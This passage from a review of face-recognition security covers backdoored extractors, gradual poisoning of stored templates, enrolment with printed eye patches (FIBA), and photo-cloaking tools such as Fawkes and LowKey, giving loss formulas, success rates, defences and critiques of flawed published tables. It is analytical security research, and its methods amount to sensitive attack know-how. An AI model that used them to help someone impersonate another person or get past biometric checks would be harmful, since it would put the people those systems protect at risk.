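The backdoor, by contrast, is strongest on LFW at 25 people, with an ASR of 89.8%, and drops to 73.6% at 100. On WebFace it hardly changes after 10 people. The LFW figures could mean that a backdoor weakens as the network learns more about faces, which would help operators of large systems. But some of the drop is probably chance, because the rise in the backdoor's failure rate from 14.2% to 26.4% comes from two networks, and the clean error also varies by a few points between neighbouring rows.

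### Whether the backdoor fails too

Voth and colleagues criticise the classifier attacks because the poisoned networks recognise ordinary faces badly and the backdoor works well only at high FMRs. The next table, for networks trained on 100 people and tested on LFW, supports the first criticism throughout but the second only in part. Each cell gives the FNMR on clean photographs and then on triggered ones, at an FMR of 0.1%.

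| Model | Hat | Digital sunglasses | Physical sunglasses | Red square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 44.6% / 71.6% | 57.5% / 81.1% | 46.0% / 63.0% | 73.2% / 94.0% |
| ArcFace | 41.0% / 26.4% | 59.1% / 29.5% | 34.9% / 17.6% | 66.0% / 21.2% |
| MagFace | 53.8% / 86.3% | 77.3% / 93.1% | 45.6% / 81.3% | 79.8% / 96.0% |
| QMagFace | 63.3% / 60.7% | 75.6% / 92.7% | 56.9% / 85.0% | 91.3% / 98.3% |

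Even the best of these 16 networks rejected more than a third of rightful users. On WebFace, which was usually harder, the best network trained on 100 people rejected just over half.

The attack is also weak on FaceNet, MagFace and QMagFace, where the ASR ranges from about 2% to 39%. With the red square, the triggered AUC is 56.6% for MagFace and 51.7% for QMagFace, little better than guessing. Neither network has learned a link between the square and the target that an open-set system would use.

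ArcFace is the exception. Its ASR is between 70% and 82% for all four triggers at an FMR of 0.1%, the level that the Frontex guidelines recommend. With physical sunglasses and 25 people in training, the ASR reaches 98.4%, but the same network rejects 58% of rightful users. The trigger works on strangers, but the attack fails because the network is unfit for use.

Even the ArcFace success rates lack a baseline, because the figures above do not include how often an unpoisoned network would match the same triggered photographs.

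Physical sunglasses had a higher ASR than digital ones on all four models in the LFW test, although Chen's experiments, where worn glasses gave uneven results, might suggest the opposite. On WebFace, however, the attack on ArcFace had an ASR of 46.5% with the physical pair and 77.4% with the digital pair. The evidence is too mixed to rank the two kinds of trigger.

The published tables also contain errors. In the LFW results for physical sunglasses and the red square, the row labels giving the number of people are out of order, so the figures above assume that the six rows run from 5 to 100 as they do elsewhere. In the WebFace results for FaceNet with physical sunglasses, the FNMR rises from 62.5% to 65.9% when the threshold becomes looser, which is impossible, and two columns duplicate ArcFace's figures almost exactly. Two tables give different values for the same experiment with QMagFace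 and the hat on WebFace. These errors don't change the overall pattern, but single cells are less reliable than the trend across many of them.

### Classification or too few people

Ordinary extractors, such as the one Deng and colleagues trained on CASIA-WebFace, learn through classification and compare strangers very well. Classification itself therefore cannot be what ruins the networks in these tables, and these results do not prove that a backdoor learned through classification cannot carry over to strangers.

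The small number of people is the more likely cause. No one would build a commercial extractor from 100 people, with or without poison. A network trained from scratch has too few faces to learn from to tell how strangers differ, and one that starts from a good extractor can lose that ability as it adapts to a much easier task. Training on more people would fix either problem, and the clean errors do fall steeply between 5 and 50 people.

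It is hard to tell how far the error rates would keep falling with more people. On WebFace, doubling the number of people from 50 to 100 cuts ArcFace's clean FNMR by a fifth. If every further doubling did the same, a network trained on 10,575 people would have an FNMR of about 12%. The same calculation for LFW gives about 24%. A normal ArcFace network has a far lower FNMR than both, so either the FNMR must start falling faster at some point or something besides the number of people is limiting these networks.

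The poison may be one cause of the high error rates on clean faces. All four ArcFace networks in the table above trained on 100 people, so the number of people cannot explain why their clean FNMR on LFW ranges from 34.9% with physical sunglasses to 66.0% with the red square. Either the choice of trigger affects how well the network learns ordinary faces, or results vary widely between training runs. Training a network on the same 100 people without poison would show how much of the error comes from the small training set alone. Repeating the attack with thousands of people, while keeping the loss and the poison ratio fixed, would show whether the backdoor still works when the network is accurate enough to deploy.

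Le Roux and colleagues later answered much of that question. They planted working open-set backdoors in large-margin extractors trained on 85,000 people, and did so through data poisoning alone.

Voth and colleagues' finding therefore holds for classifiers of up to 100 people. It is a good reason not to assume that a closed-set success rate applies at a border gate, since a network can score well on known faces and be useless on new ones. But it gives little reason to think that a border gate is safe from poisoned labels.

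### A loss with two aims

Voth and colleagues responded to the failure by changing how the attacker trains the network. Their method, Feature Stabilized Trigger Loss (FSTL), grew out of team member Dane's bachelor thesis at the Technical University of Darmstadt, *Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2023). Dane describes a loss with two parts, one that makes the network behave normally without the trigger and one that produces the malicious match when the trigger is present.

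An invented loss with the same two aims shows why this can succeed where a small classifier fails. It is a teaching example and not the formula of FSTL:

$$\ell=\lVert f(x)-f_0(x)\rVert_2^2+\lVert f(T(x))-c\rVert_2^2$$

Here *f*<sub>0</sub> is a good extractor the attacker starts from, and *f* is the copy he is training. *T* adds the trigger to the photograph *x*, and *c* is a point he has reserved for triggered faces. All embeddings have length 1. The first term is small if the copy gives clean photographs the same embeddings as the original, and the second is small if the copy embeds every triggered face near *c*.

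Suppose that a triggered face starts 80 degrees from *c*. The squared distance between two lists of length 1 at an angle θ is 2 − 2 cos θ, so the second term starts at 1.65, while the first is zero because nothing has changed yet. If the network moved all faces, clean and triggered, 40 degrees towards *c*, each term would be 0.47, for a total of 0.94. If it moved only the triggered faces, all the way to *c*, the total would be zero. Training therefore favours a network that moves triggered faces to *c* and leaves clean faces where they are.

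A classifier that identifies 100 people has no equivalent of the first term. Its loss depends only on whether it identifies those 100 correctly, so training can lower the loss even while the embeddings of strangers begin to overlap. To protect strangers, the attacker also has to compute the first term on photographs of many different people.

In an ordinary backdoor, the two aims need not conflict as they did in the changed loss for master faces, because the backdoor only needs the triggered faces to lie close to one another. Le Roux and colleagues describe this as reserving a region of the embedding space, which has 512 dimensions and therefore plenty of room for one more region. They say this agrees with earlier work by Voth's team.

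In practice, the attack depends on an accomplice who enrols while wearing the trigger, as in the all-to-one attacks of Le Roux and colleagues. A clerk who asks people to remove hats and sunglasses before the enrolment photograph would stop it.

Voth and colleagues tested both physical and digital triggers on several strong face-recognition systems. Dane calls the method "highly effective" on open-set systems. To be highly effective, an attack has to keep the clean FNMR close to the original model's and lower the triggered FNMR at a strict FMR, in the same network and at the same threshold. ArcFace with the hat lowered the triggered FNMR but did not keep the clean FNMR close to the original. The description also comes from the group that designed the method. Le Roux and colleagues built on the method's framework but replaced the special loss with poisoned data, so their success does not replicate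 FSTL.

### Who could use the special loss

FSTL requires control of the training loss as well as the data, so Le Roux and colleagues classify it as a white-box attack, one in which the attacker controls the training process. Someone who only slips photographs into a public dataset cannot use it, because the company that downloads the dataset will train with its own loss. As with the Master Key, the realistic attackers are firms that train networks for others and people who publish trained networks for download. Dane notes that companies often outsource face-recognition development.

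Inspecting the supplier's photographs will not reveal the altered loss. It can also miss the trigger, because the supplier can add it to photographs during training and show the customer a clean dataset. Customers can keep the backdoor out by retraining from scratch on checked photographs with their own code. A customer who lacks the resources to retrain has to examine the finished network.

Dane argues that since the classifier attacks do not carry over to open-set systems, the defences built against them do not apply either. This is true of some defences, such as STRIP, which relies on a classifier's predicted names, because an extractor does not predict any. But a method that finds altered photographs in a training set does not depend on how the network later uses them, so it could still help against an attacker who has access only to the data.

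The model pairing that Unnervik and colleagues designed is the most promising check for a finished network. According to Le Roux and colleagues, Voth's team warned that no defence existed against open-set backdoors. Le Roux and colleagues suppose that pairing would also work against backdoors that anyone can trigger, but they did not test this. They also point out that pairing needs at least one model known to be clean, which an operator who buys both models from outside suppliers may not have.

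## Poisoning the enrolled record instead of the training set

A network trained on clean photographs can still accept an impostor if an attacker has poisoned the stored template that the system compares with the impostor's face. The attacker needs a way to change what the system has stored about one person, but doesn't need access to the training set or the loss function.

### Templates that keep learning

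People age, grow beards and start wearing glasses, so a template made at enrollment gradually matches them less well. Some systems therefore add new images to the template. In supervised updating, users first confirm who they are, for instance with a password. In unsupervised updating, the system adds any image that matches the existing template closely enough.

Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, in *Biometric Backdoors* (2019), studied how an attacker could exploit unsupervised updating. The attacker shows the camera a series of disguised faces. The first is close enough to the victim's template for the system to accept it, and each later one is a little more like the attacker's own face. The system adds every accepted image to the template and eventually accepts the attacker without a disguise. This creates a one-to-one backdoor with the attacker's own face as the trigger.

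The disguise is a pair of glasses with a coloured pattern that the attacker computes for the network, like the adversarial glasses of Sharif and colleagues. The simulated system uses the same threshold for entry and for updating, so a disguise that it accepts already opens the device. The poisoning adds lasting access without the glasses.

### How the template moves

Suppose the system stores *n* embeddings and accepts a new one, *x*, if it lies within a distance *r* of their average, *c*<sub>n</sub>. After accepting *x*, it recalculates the average:

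$$c_{n+1}=c_n+\frac{x-c_n}{n+1}$$

One image can therefore move the centre by at most *r*/(*n* + 1), and each further image moves it less because the template contains more images.

In an invented example with two numbers per embedding, the victim has enrolled ten photographs, all at (0, 0), and *r* is 1. The attacker's undisguised face is at (1.2, 0.9), which is 1.5 from the centre, so the system rejects him. He does not know exactly where the boundary is, so he aims to place each disguise 0.9 from the current centre, in the direction of his own face.

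| Accepted disguises | Position of the latest disguise | Centre of the template | Distance from the centre to the attacker's bare face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | (0, 0) | 1.50 |
| 1 | (0.72, 0.54) | (0.07, 0.05) | 1.42 |
| 2 | (0.79, 0.59) | (0.13, 0.09) | 1.34 |
| 3 | (0.85, 0.63) | (0.18, 0.14) | 1.27 |
| 8 | (1.09, 0.82) | (0.41, 0.31) | 0.99 |

After the system has accepted eight disguises, the attacker's bare face is inside the boundary. The victim's original photographs lie 0.51 from the new centre, so the system still accepts the victim, who does not notice the attack.

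Enrolling more photographs or updating the record only on closer matches would slow the attack. With 40 enrolled photographs instead of ten, the attacker would need about 30 disguises. With ten photographs, he would need 22 disguises, each aimed 0.45 from the centre, if the system still admitted people within 1 but updated only on images within 0.5.

A system that compares a new face with the nearest stored image, instead of the average of the stored images, is much easier to poison. The first disguise, at (0.72, 0.54), is only 0.6 from the attacker's bare face, so the attacker needs just one accepted image.

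### How many attempts the attacker needs

Lovisotto and colleagues simulated the attack on 1,000 attacker-victim pairs from VGGFace2, with ten enrolled photographs per victim. The attacker has one photograph of the victim and knows the network, the comparison rule and the threshold, but does not know which photographs the victim enrolled. The attacker must also present himself to the victim's device repeatedly, which is easier for a colleague or flatmate than for a thief.

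The attacker first practises on other people's templates to guess which disguises the system will accept. With ten practice pairs, the disguises chosen this way worked in 79% to 83% of cases, depending on the network.

They counted an attack as successful once the system accepted more than half of the photographs of the attacker without glasses. The ranges below cover three networks (FaceNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50), and the numbers of attempts include rejected ones.

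| Comparison rule and weighting of stored images | ASR after 1 attempt | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, all equal | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| Average, recent ones count more | 6–12% | 55–86% | 95–100% |
| Nearest image, all equal | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| Nearest image, recent ones count more | 86–98% | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Learned boundary, all equal | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |
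| Learned boundary, recent ones count more | 10–13% | 49–63% | 71–80% |

The learned boundary comes from a one-class support vector machine, a program that fits a border around the stored images. Giving recent images more weight helps a template adapt as its owner's appearance changes, but after three attempts it had also helped the attacker under every rule.

The Oxford system's other errors hardly changed during the attack. In earlier work by Biggio and colleagues, the system rejected the victim more than 90% of the time after ten injected images. That system started from five images and discarded old ones as new ones arrived, so the injected images gradually replaced the victim's, whereas the Oxford system kept every image.

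Several choices make the simulated attacker's task easier. The researchers set each threshold where the FMR and FNMR are equal, between 0.9% and 3.0%. This FMR is at least nine times the 0.1% in the Frontex guidelines, and a stricter threshold would allow less change at each step. The simulation also accepted an attempt if at least half of the attacker's photographs in that disguise passed, and then added one of the passing photographs. A person at a real camera shows one face at a time, and that one may fail.

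The experiments also tested the glasses only as images that software pasted onto photographs, where they covered 8.6% of the pixels on average. A real attacker would have to make a new pair for each step and place their embedding precisely despite changes in light and pose. Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge that this is harder than a single impersonation.

The victim also did not use the device during the attack. In the invented example, ten ordinary unlocks after the first disguise would pull the centre back from 0.08 to 0.04. Under the nearest-image rule they would make no difference, because the template would still contain the disguised image.

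### When the attacker does not know the network

An attacker who does not know the target network can design the glasses on another network and hope they also work on the target. The table gives the ASR after ten attempts for the rule that averages all images with equal weight. One of the four networks has the FaceNet design but was trained on CASIA-WebFace instead of VGGFace2.

| Network used to design the glasses | Attack on FaceNet | On FaceNet trained on CASIA-WebFace | On ResNet-50 | On VGG16 |
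|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 77% | 22% | 12% | 9% |
| FaceNet trained on CASIA-WebFace | 9% | 85% | 11% | 9% |
| ResNet-50 | 13% | 23% | 97% | 13% |
| VGG16 | 5% | 11% | 14% | 85% |

Changing only the training data cut the attack success rate from 77% to 22% in one direction and from 85% to 9% in the other. So knowing that a product uses a published design is of limited help to an attacker who cannot get the trained weights. Across all three comparison rules, the attack success rate averaged about 90% on a known network and 14% on an unknown one.

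Even 14% overstates what a complete outsider could do, because the attacker still practised on the target system to learn which disguises it accepts. For 85% of the pairs, the target also rejected every disguise, so a device that locks after a few rejections would have stopped the attacker before he changed anything.

### Detecting a template that drifts one way

In the invented example, every disguise lies in the same direction from the template's centre. Lovisotto and colleagues based their detector on this pattern. It takes the direction from the centre to each new image and calculates the cosine of the angle between two consecutive directions. If the cosine is too high, the system removes the images from the template.

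The attacker's first two disguises have a cosine of 1. Two ordinary photographs of the victim, at (0.3, 0.1) and (−0.1, 0.2), have a cosine of −0.14. But if the victim starts wearing sunglasses and the next two images are at (0.4, −0.3) and (0.5, −0.3), their cosine is above 0.99, and the detector cannot distinguish the sunglasses from an attack.

The researchers tested this problem on more than a million legitimate updates, grouped so that consecutive photographs shared a feature, such as similar age, a turned head, a beard or glasses. They set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged legitimate updates at the same rate as it missed poisoned ones.

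| Legitimate change | Both error rates on FaceNet | On ResNet-50 | On VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 6.8% | 7.1% | 4.5% |
| Pose | 6.3% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Facial hair | 7.6% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| Glasses or sunglasses | 14.3% | 14.6% | 11.3% |
| All together | 7.7% | 7.9% | 5.4% |

When the detector raises a false alarm, the system discards a genuine update but doesn't necessarily lock the owner out. However, the detector is most likely to discard updates that reflect a consistent change in appearance, which are the changes that updating is meant to track. Someone who wears sunglasses all summer could have one update in seven discarded.

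The detector caught over 99% of attacks at the second attempt, when the system still accepted fewer than 6% of the attacker's undisguised photographs. That is better than expected from the error rates in the table, so the first two disguises must be easier to catch than later ones.

The result comes from the rule that uses the average. Under the nearest-image rule, 38% to 61% of attacks succeed after a single image, before the detector has two images to compare. The test also submitted the disguises consecutively. If the owner unlocked the phone between the attacker's visits, no two disguises would be consecutive, and this comparison could miss them.

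### Updating in phones and laptops

Apple's Face ID updates itself. According to Apple's undated guide *Facial matching security*, it may keep data from a successful match if the quality is sufficient, or from a near miss if the user enters the passcode immediately afterwards. It discards the new data after a finite but unspecified number of matches, and resetting Face ID deletes everything. Poisoned data would therefore expire unless the attacker's later unlocks kept replacing it.

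There are other reasons why the Oxford success rates do not carry over to Face ID. Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology*, also undated, states that a random stranger has a less than one in a million chance of unlocking a phone, and that Face ID allows five failed attempts before requiring the passcode. Face ID also compares depth and infrared images, whereas the Oxford glasses were coloured patterns on ordinary photographs. No result here shows whether a physical version of the glasses would get past these checks.

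Windows Hello, the face login on Windows computers, gives users more control over updates. Microsoft's *Windows Hello common issues and troubleshooting tips* explains that the "Improve Recognition" option adds another face template. Users who want to keep only the latest scan can remove the old one and make a new one. Lovisotto and colleagues noted in 2019 that Windows Hello requires a PIN or password before an update, so an attacker without one could not shift the template unnoticed.

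At Black Hat USA 2025, Baptiste David and Tillmann Osswald of the German security firm ERNW presented Faceplant, an attack on the business version of Windows Hello. Their Insinuator post, *Windows Hello for Business*, describes it as planting biometric templates. TechSpot reported that the attacker needs administrative access and tampers with the stored templates instead of showing the camera a fake face. Microsoft's Enhanced Sign-in Security mode should make direct tampering harder, because it creates face templates in an isolated part of the system and encrypts them with keys that only that part can use.

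### One enrolment that lets many people in

The second way to poison a record is to enrol a manipulated face. In the Facial Identity Backdoor Attack (FIBA), a corrupt insider enrols while wearing a printed patch around the eyes. Anyone who later wears the same patch can pass as the insider. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* gives the example of a student who registers a disguised face with the university and sells the patch to outsiders. The attack does not change the feature extractor that the supplier trained.

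It works because extractors rely heavily on a small part of the face. The researchers, at Zhejiang University, covered various regions on 1,000 pairs of different people and found that hiding the eyes or nose made the two faces look much more alike to the network. They then optimised a patch *p* to fill the gap with features of its own:

$$\max_p\;\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos\bigl(f(x_i\oplus p),\,f(x_v\oplus p)\bigr)$$

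Here *f* is the extractor, *x*<sub>v</sub> is the insider's face, the *x*<sub>i</sub> are *k* faces collected from elsewhere, and ⊕ *p* means "wearing the patch". Both faces being compared wear the patch, which makes the task easier than matching a disguised stranger to an ordinary enrolled photograph.

The team designed patches on one network, MobileFace, using faces from the CelebA-HQ collection, and tested them on five others. FIBA's attack success rate was between 92% and almost 100%, compared with 0.2% to 85% for a patch worn only by the attacker. The extractor trained on CASIA data was among the most vulnerable, at 99% to 100%. When the team used LFW photographs to design the patch, the success rate on the five other networks dropped to between 52% and 86%, which the team attributes to LFW's lower image quality.

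Ordinary faces without a patch matched in at most 1.5% of comparisons. Two people wearing the same plain patch would have been a more useful baseline, but the researchers report no success rate for that.

### Five commercial services and three devices

For the commercial services, the team designed the patches using five networks together. It first pasted them onto 500 photographs, then printed them for volunteers. Five volunteers supplied the enrolled faces and five others acted as attackers, giving 25 pairs.

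| Service | Patch pasted on by software | Uploaded enrolment image, attacker wears a printed patch | Both wear a printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcSoft | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Face++ | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Alibaba | 99.6% | 60% | 56% |
| Tencent | 42.7% | 24% | 32% |
| Huawei | 18.6% | 16% | 8% |

With 25 pairs, each pair counts for four percentage points, so the differences between the last two columns could be due to chance, but the gap between vendors is too large to be chance. Huawei's service required a similarity of 0.93 for a match, the highest of the five, although each vendor uses its own scale. The researchers suggest that Huawei and Tencent may use stronger models or detect the patch.

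They then tested three access-control devices from Hikvision, MoreDian and SenseTime, all of which check for live faces. Attackers could adjust the patch up to three times, so these rates reflect several attempts.

| Device | Patch only | Patch and face mask |
|---|---|---|
| D-1 | 13 of 25 (52%) | 25 of 25 |
| D-2 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| D-3 | 5 of 25 (20%) | 25 of 25 |

The paper reports 42% for D-1, which does not match its own count, and it gives two conflicting lists of which manufacturer made each device.

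A physical ASR of 100% on every device therefore required a face mask. The devices are advertised as able to recognise people in masks. The mask covered the lower face and the patch surrounded the eyes, so little of the attacker's face was visible and the patch dominated the comparison. The team did not report whether a mask with an arbitrary patch would also have worked. A device with a true success rate of 89% would still produce 25 successes out of 25 about one time in 20, and the same few volunteers appear in all the pairs.

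Asking people to take off their masks would remove the conditions for the 100% result on two of the three devices. Checking the enrolment photograph would stop the attack earlier, since a human reviewer would be likely to notice a printed patch around the eyes. However, users in the team's survey said they were rarely supervised when they enrolled. The team also tried to retrain an extractor to resist the patch, but this failed because accuracy on ordinary faces soon fell as well.

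### Who is exposed, and whether deletion helps

| | Poisoned training set | Gradually shifted template | Poisoned enrolment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access the attacker needs | Some training data, sometimes the whole training process | One photograph of the victim and repeated use of the device | An insider who can enrol |
| Who can get in | Depends on the trigger | The attacker | Anyone with the patch |
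| What is at risk | Potentially every system that uses the network | One person's account | Everything the insider's record opens |
| Repair | Retrain or replace the network, then enrol users again | Reset one template | Delete one record |

FIBA resembles the all-to-one backdoors of Le Roux and colleagues, in which an accomplice also enrols with the trigger. One reason to poison the training set instead is that the trigger is easier to hide. Theirs could be a small patch or a faint wave, while FIBA's has to cover the features that identify a face. FIBA also cannot be used to impersonate someone who enrolled normally.

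Deleting the insider's record makes every copy of the patch useless, and resetting a drifting template removes the attacker along with the victim's old images. But the operator first has to know which record to delete or reset. The entry log helps with FIBA, because every intruder appears under the insider's name, perhaps at two gates at the same time. With a shifted template, the log shows only what look like normal unlocks by the owner. Deletion also doesn't change the network's reliance on the eye region, so the next insider can enrol with a new patch.

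## Photographs altered by their owners to spoil scraped training sets

Some people poison their own photographs before posting them, to try to stop face-recognition systems from identifying them. Companies such as Clearview AI have scraped billions of photographs from the web and built recognisers from them without asking the people shown. Scraping can also bring hostile poison into a training set, but people who alter their own photographs only want to be misidentified. They cannot alter the pictures a street camera takes of them, so they hope that a recogniser trained on their altered photographs will fail on those pictures.

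Altering one's own photographs to spoil a scraped training set is a clean-label attack, because the photographs keep the right name. It uses no trigger, because the owner wants the recogniser to fail on every ordinary picture of them. Ideally, the poison ratio is 100% of that person's images, though these are only a tiny share of the training set.

### How Fawkes alters a photograph

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, called the alteration a cloak. Their program looks through a public dataset for a person whose embeddings are far from the user's. It then pairs each of the user's photographs *x* with a photograph *x*<sub>T</sub> of that person and searches for a small change δ that solves

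$$\min_{\delta}\;\lVert f(x_T)-f(x+\delta)\rVert_2+\lambda\max\bigl(|\delta|-\rho,\,0\bigr)$$

Here *f* is a feature extractor, and |δ| measures how visible the change is. The first term moves the photograph's embedding towards the other person's. The second adds a penalty, weighted by λ, if the change exceeds the limit ρ. The hidden-trigger attack on Bush and Powell used almost the same calculation.

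The other person doesn't need to be in the tracker's collection. In an invented example with two numbers per embedding, a new, unaltered photograph of Alice is at (1, 0), and the nearest photograph of Ben is at (0.6, 0.8). The tracker gives the new photograph the name of the closest photograph in the collection.

| Photographs collected under Alice's name | Distance to the nearest of them | Distance to Ben | Name given |
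|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, at (0.96, 0.28) | 0.28 | 0.89 | Alice |
| Cloaked, at (−0.8, 0.6) | 1.90 | 0.89 | Ben |
| Cloaked, plus one unaltered | 0.28 | 0.89 | Alice |
| Cloaked, but a new extractor places them at (0.8, −0.6) | 0.63 | 0.89 | Alice |

The cloak works in the second row because Ben is closer to the real Alice than her cloaked photographs are. A small collection may contain no one that close to her. When Shan and colleagues limited a recogniser to two people, the protection rate (the share of new photographs it misidentified) fell to 68%. With more than six people, it was above 99%. The last two rows show two ways cloaking can fail, and later experiments confirmed both.

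### CASIA-WebFace and the commercial tests

In the Fawkes experiments, Shan and colleagues trained two of their four feature extractors on CASIA-WebFace and the other two on VGGFace2. They also used CASIA-WebFace to represent the photographs a tracker would scrape to train a network from scratch. In that test they cloaked every training photograph of one of the 10,575 people. The average person has about 45 of the 475,137 training images, so roughly 0.01% of the images were cloaked. The network misidentified every new photograph of the protected person.

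Protection was also perfect when the user and the tracker had the same extractor. When the extractors differed, ordinary cloaks moved the embedding much less. Shan and colleagues therefore trained the user's extractor further on adversarial examples, so that only changes likely to affect other networks would move its embeddings far. Cloaks made with these "robust" extractors had protection rates of 95% to 100% in all the combinations tested.

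The best-known results came from three commercial services:

| Service | Protection without a cloak | Ordinary cloak | Robust cloak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Face | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Face++ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

All these figures come from tests on one co-author, who supplied 50 photographs for upload and 32 for testing. A service that correctly recognised this person 9% of the time would still miss all 32 about one time in 20. Testing one person also does not measure how much protection varies from face to face.

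Shan and colleagues found weaknesses in their own method. Protection fell below 39% when more than 15% of a user's photographs in the collection were unaltered. A second account with specially altered pictures of someone else kept protection above 87% while the unaltered share stayed below 31%, but the user had to know the tracker's extractor. Protection was 64% against a tracker whose extractor had much more robust training than the user's, and a more visible cloak restored it to 100%. They also warned that a later technique might expose photographs that a cloak protects today.

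### LowKey and a larger test

Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, aimed at systems that compare a new face with stored photographs and may never train on those photographs at all. Such protection resembles a poisoned template more than a poisoned training set. Apart from a scaling factor, LowKey chooses the altered photograph *x*′ to maximise

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(\lVert f_i(A(x))-f_i(A(x'))\rVert_2^2+\lVert f_i(A(x))-f_i(A(G(x')))\rVert_2^2\Bigr)-\alpha\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x')$$

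The program attacks *n* = 4 extractors *f*<sub>i</sub> at once, so that the change is more likely to work on an unknown extractor. *A* finds, crops and aligns the face. *G* blurs the picture, and the blurred term favours coarse changes that survive smoothing. LPIPS estimates how different the two pictures look to a person, and α sets the weight of that estimate.

The test used FaceScrub, a collection of photographs of 530 celebrities. Cherepanova and colleagues protected all the stored photographs of 100 of them, then submitted new, unaltered photographs of the same people. They counted how often the right person was the closest match and, for Amazon, also how often that person was among the 50 closest, since police often work from a list of candidates.

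| Service and measure | Unaltered photographs stored | Fawkes photographs stored | LowKey photographs stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, closest match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, among the 50 closest | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, closest match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

These are recognition rates, so lower figures mean better protection. Even at its strongest setting, Fawkes gave almost no protection when the system returned a list of 50 candidates. The LowKey team had an interest in a poor result for its rival, but its test on 100 people is far better evidence than a test on one co-author.

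In its own tests, LowKey protected full-size photographs less well than small ones. On full-size photographs of ten people, the strongest version still left Amazon with a 32.5% chance of including the right person in a list of 50 matches. With a weaker, less visible version, the chance was 59.5%. Saving the standard test images as JPEGs raised Amazon's figure only from 2.4% to 3.8%. LowKey also left visible spots and changes in skin texture. All these commercial results come from the services of 2020 and 2021 and don't show what the same companies' software can do now.

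### Photographs with nothing to learn

A different approach tries to stop the network from learning the face at all. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, a different team from the one behind LFW, computed noise by solving

$$\min_{\theta}\;\min_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_i\mathcal L\bigl(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\bigr)$$

Here *f*<sub>θ</sub> is a classifier with weights θ, and 𝓛 is its loss on photograph *x*<sub>i</sub> with the correct name *y*<sub>i</sub>. Ordinary training adjusts only the weights to lower the loss. Huang and colleagues alternated between adjusting the weights and adjusting the noise δ<sub>i</sub>, which could change each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255. Unlike the noise in an adversarial example, which raises the loss, this noise lowers it until the classifier makes almost no mistakes. A network later trained on the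 altered photographs learns to rely on the noise because it is easier to learn than the face, so the network performs poorly on new photographs, which do not contain the noise.

In the face experiment, Huang and colleagues trained a classifier on 80% of each person's images in CASIA-WebFace. They first added noise to all the training images of 50 people, about 0.5% of the 10,575 in the set. The classifier correctly identified only 16% of new photographs of those 50 people, compared with 86% for everyone else. A different noise, described in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), reduced accuracy for protected people to 8% in the same setting.

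Both are closed-set results. When Huang and colleagues used the partly altered set to train a network for verification, it still compared photographs of the 50 protected people well, though less well than those of others, because it had learned to distinguish faces by training on the remaining 10,525 people. Verification collapsed only when they altered the entire dataset, which reduced the AUC on the LFW pairs from 0.9975 with clean training to 0.5321, close to guessing. People who post their own pictures cannot make everyone else in a training set alter theirs, so the method offers them little protection against a company whose system compares embeddings, as most large systems do.

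### A company that trains on altered photographs

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argues that no photo-altering tool can protect people for long. A user has to alter her photographs before posting them, but the company can choose its training method afterwards and change it at any time. She usually has no access to the company's recogniser, so she cannot check whether her protection works.

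If the tool is public, the company can also use it to make altered photographs for training. The team ran Fawkes and LowKey on pictures of 265 FaceScrub celebrities, then further trained a CASIA-WebFace extractor to give the altered and unaltered versions the same name. They tested the retrained extractor on other people, repeating each experiment with 20 different users who had altered all their stored photographs.

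Before the extra training, the extractor misidentified 55% to 77% of new photographs of protected users, compared with 8% for unprotected users. Afterwards, its error rate for protected users was no higher than for the average user. The company only needed to be able to run the tools on pictures of its choice, without seeing their internal code.

The company could also look for altered photographs and discard them. A detector trained on pictures of 25 people was about 99.8% accurate on pictures of 20 others, both for Fawkes at its strongest setting and for LowKey. Detection was less reliable when the tool was unfamiliar, and a detector trained only on LowKey caught 44% of the strongest Fawkes cloaks. Discarding altered photographs helps the company only if it has unaltered ones of the same person, but Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a single unaltered photograph could greatly reduce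 protection, as in the third row of the invented example.

### A company that waits

A company can also keep the photographs and try them again with a better extractor. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested this with seven extractors, none of which had been trained on altered photographs.

The original Fawkes greatly raised the error rate only on the CASIA-WebFace extractor it was designed to fool. Version 1.0, released in April 2021, caused a 100% error rate on the new extractor it targeted and worked on several older ones, but failed on MagFace. LowKey fooled MagFace but failed on CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI that the researchers had adapted to faces using CASIA-WebFace and VGGFace2. CLIP misidentified only 16% of new photographs of LowKey users, compared with about 8% of photographs of unprotected people.

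Updating the protection later did not help users whose old photographs were already in the collection. When half of a person's pictures carried the original Fawkes cloak and half carried the newer version 1.0, the error rate was only 6% on the extractor that version 1.0 had fooled completely, because the extractor could still use the older half.

These results are weaker evidence about the benefit of waiting for newer models than the paper suggests, because MagFace appeared a month before Fawkes 1.0 and CLIP appeared in the same month as LowKey. The experiments show that a different model can defeat the protection, so a company might not have to wait at all.

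A separate test on pictures of everyday objects covers a longer period. The team altered images to fool networks from 2015, then tested later networks on them. A network from December 2015 classified 8% of the altered images correctly, compared with 57% for one from October 2020. The newer network scored 83% on unaltered images, so the alterations still reduced its accuracy. Progress was uneven, and some 2019 networks did worse than one from 2018.

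A more robust extractor may be slightly less accurate on ordinary faces, but the company can run its most accurate model first and use the robust one only when the first gives a low-confidence result. With a cut-off that sent fewer than 2% of unaltered images through both models, this combination matched or exceeded MagFace's accuracy and still resisted the owners' alterations.

### Why the same success rate means less

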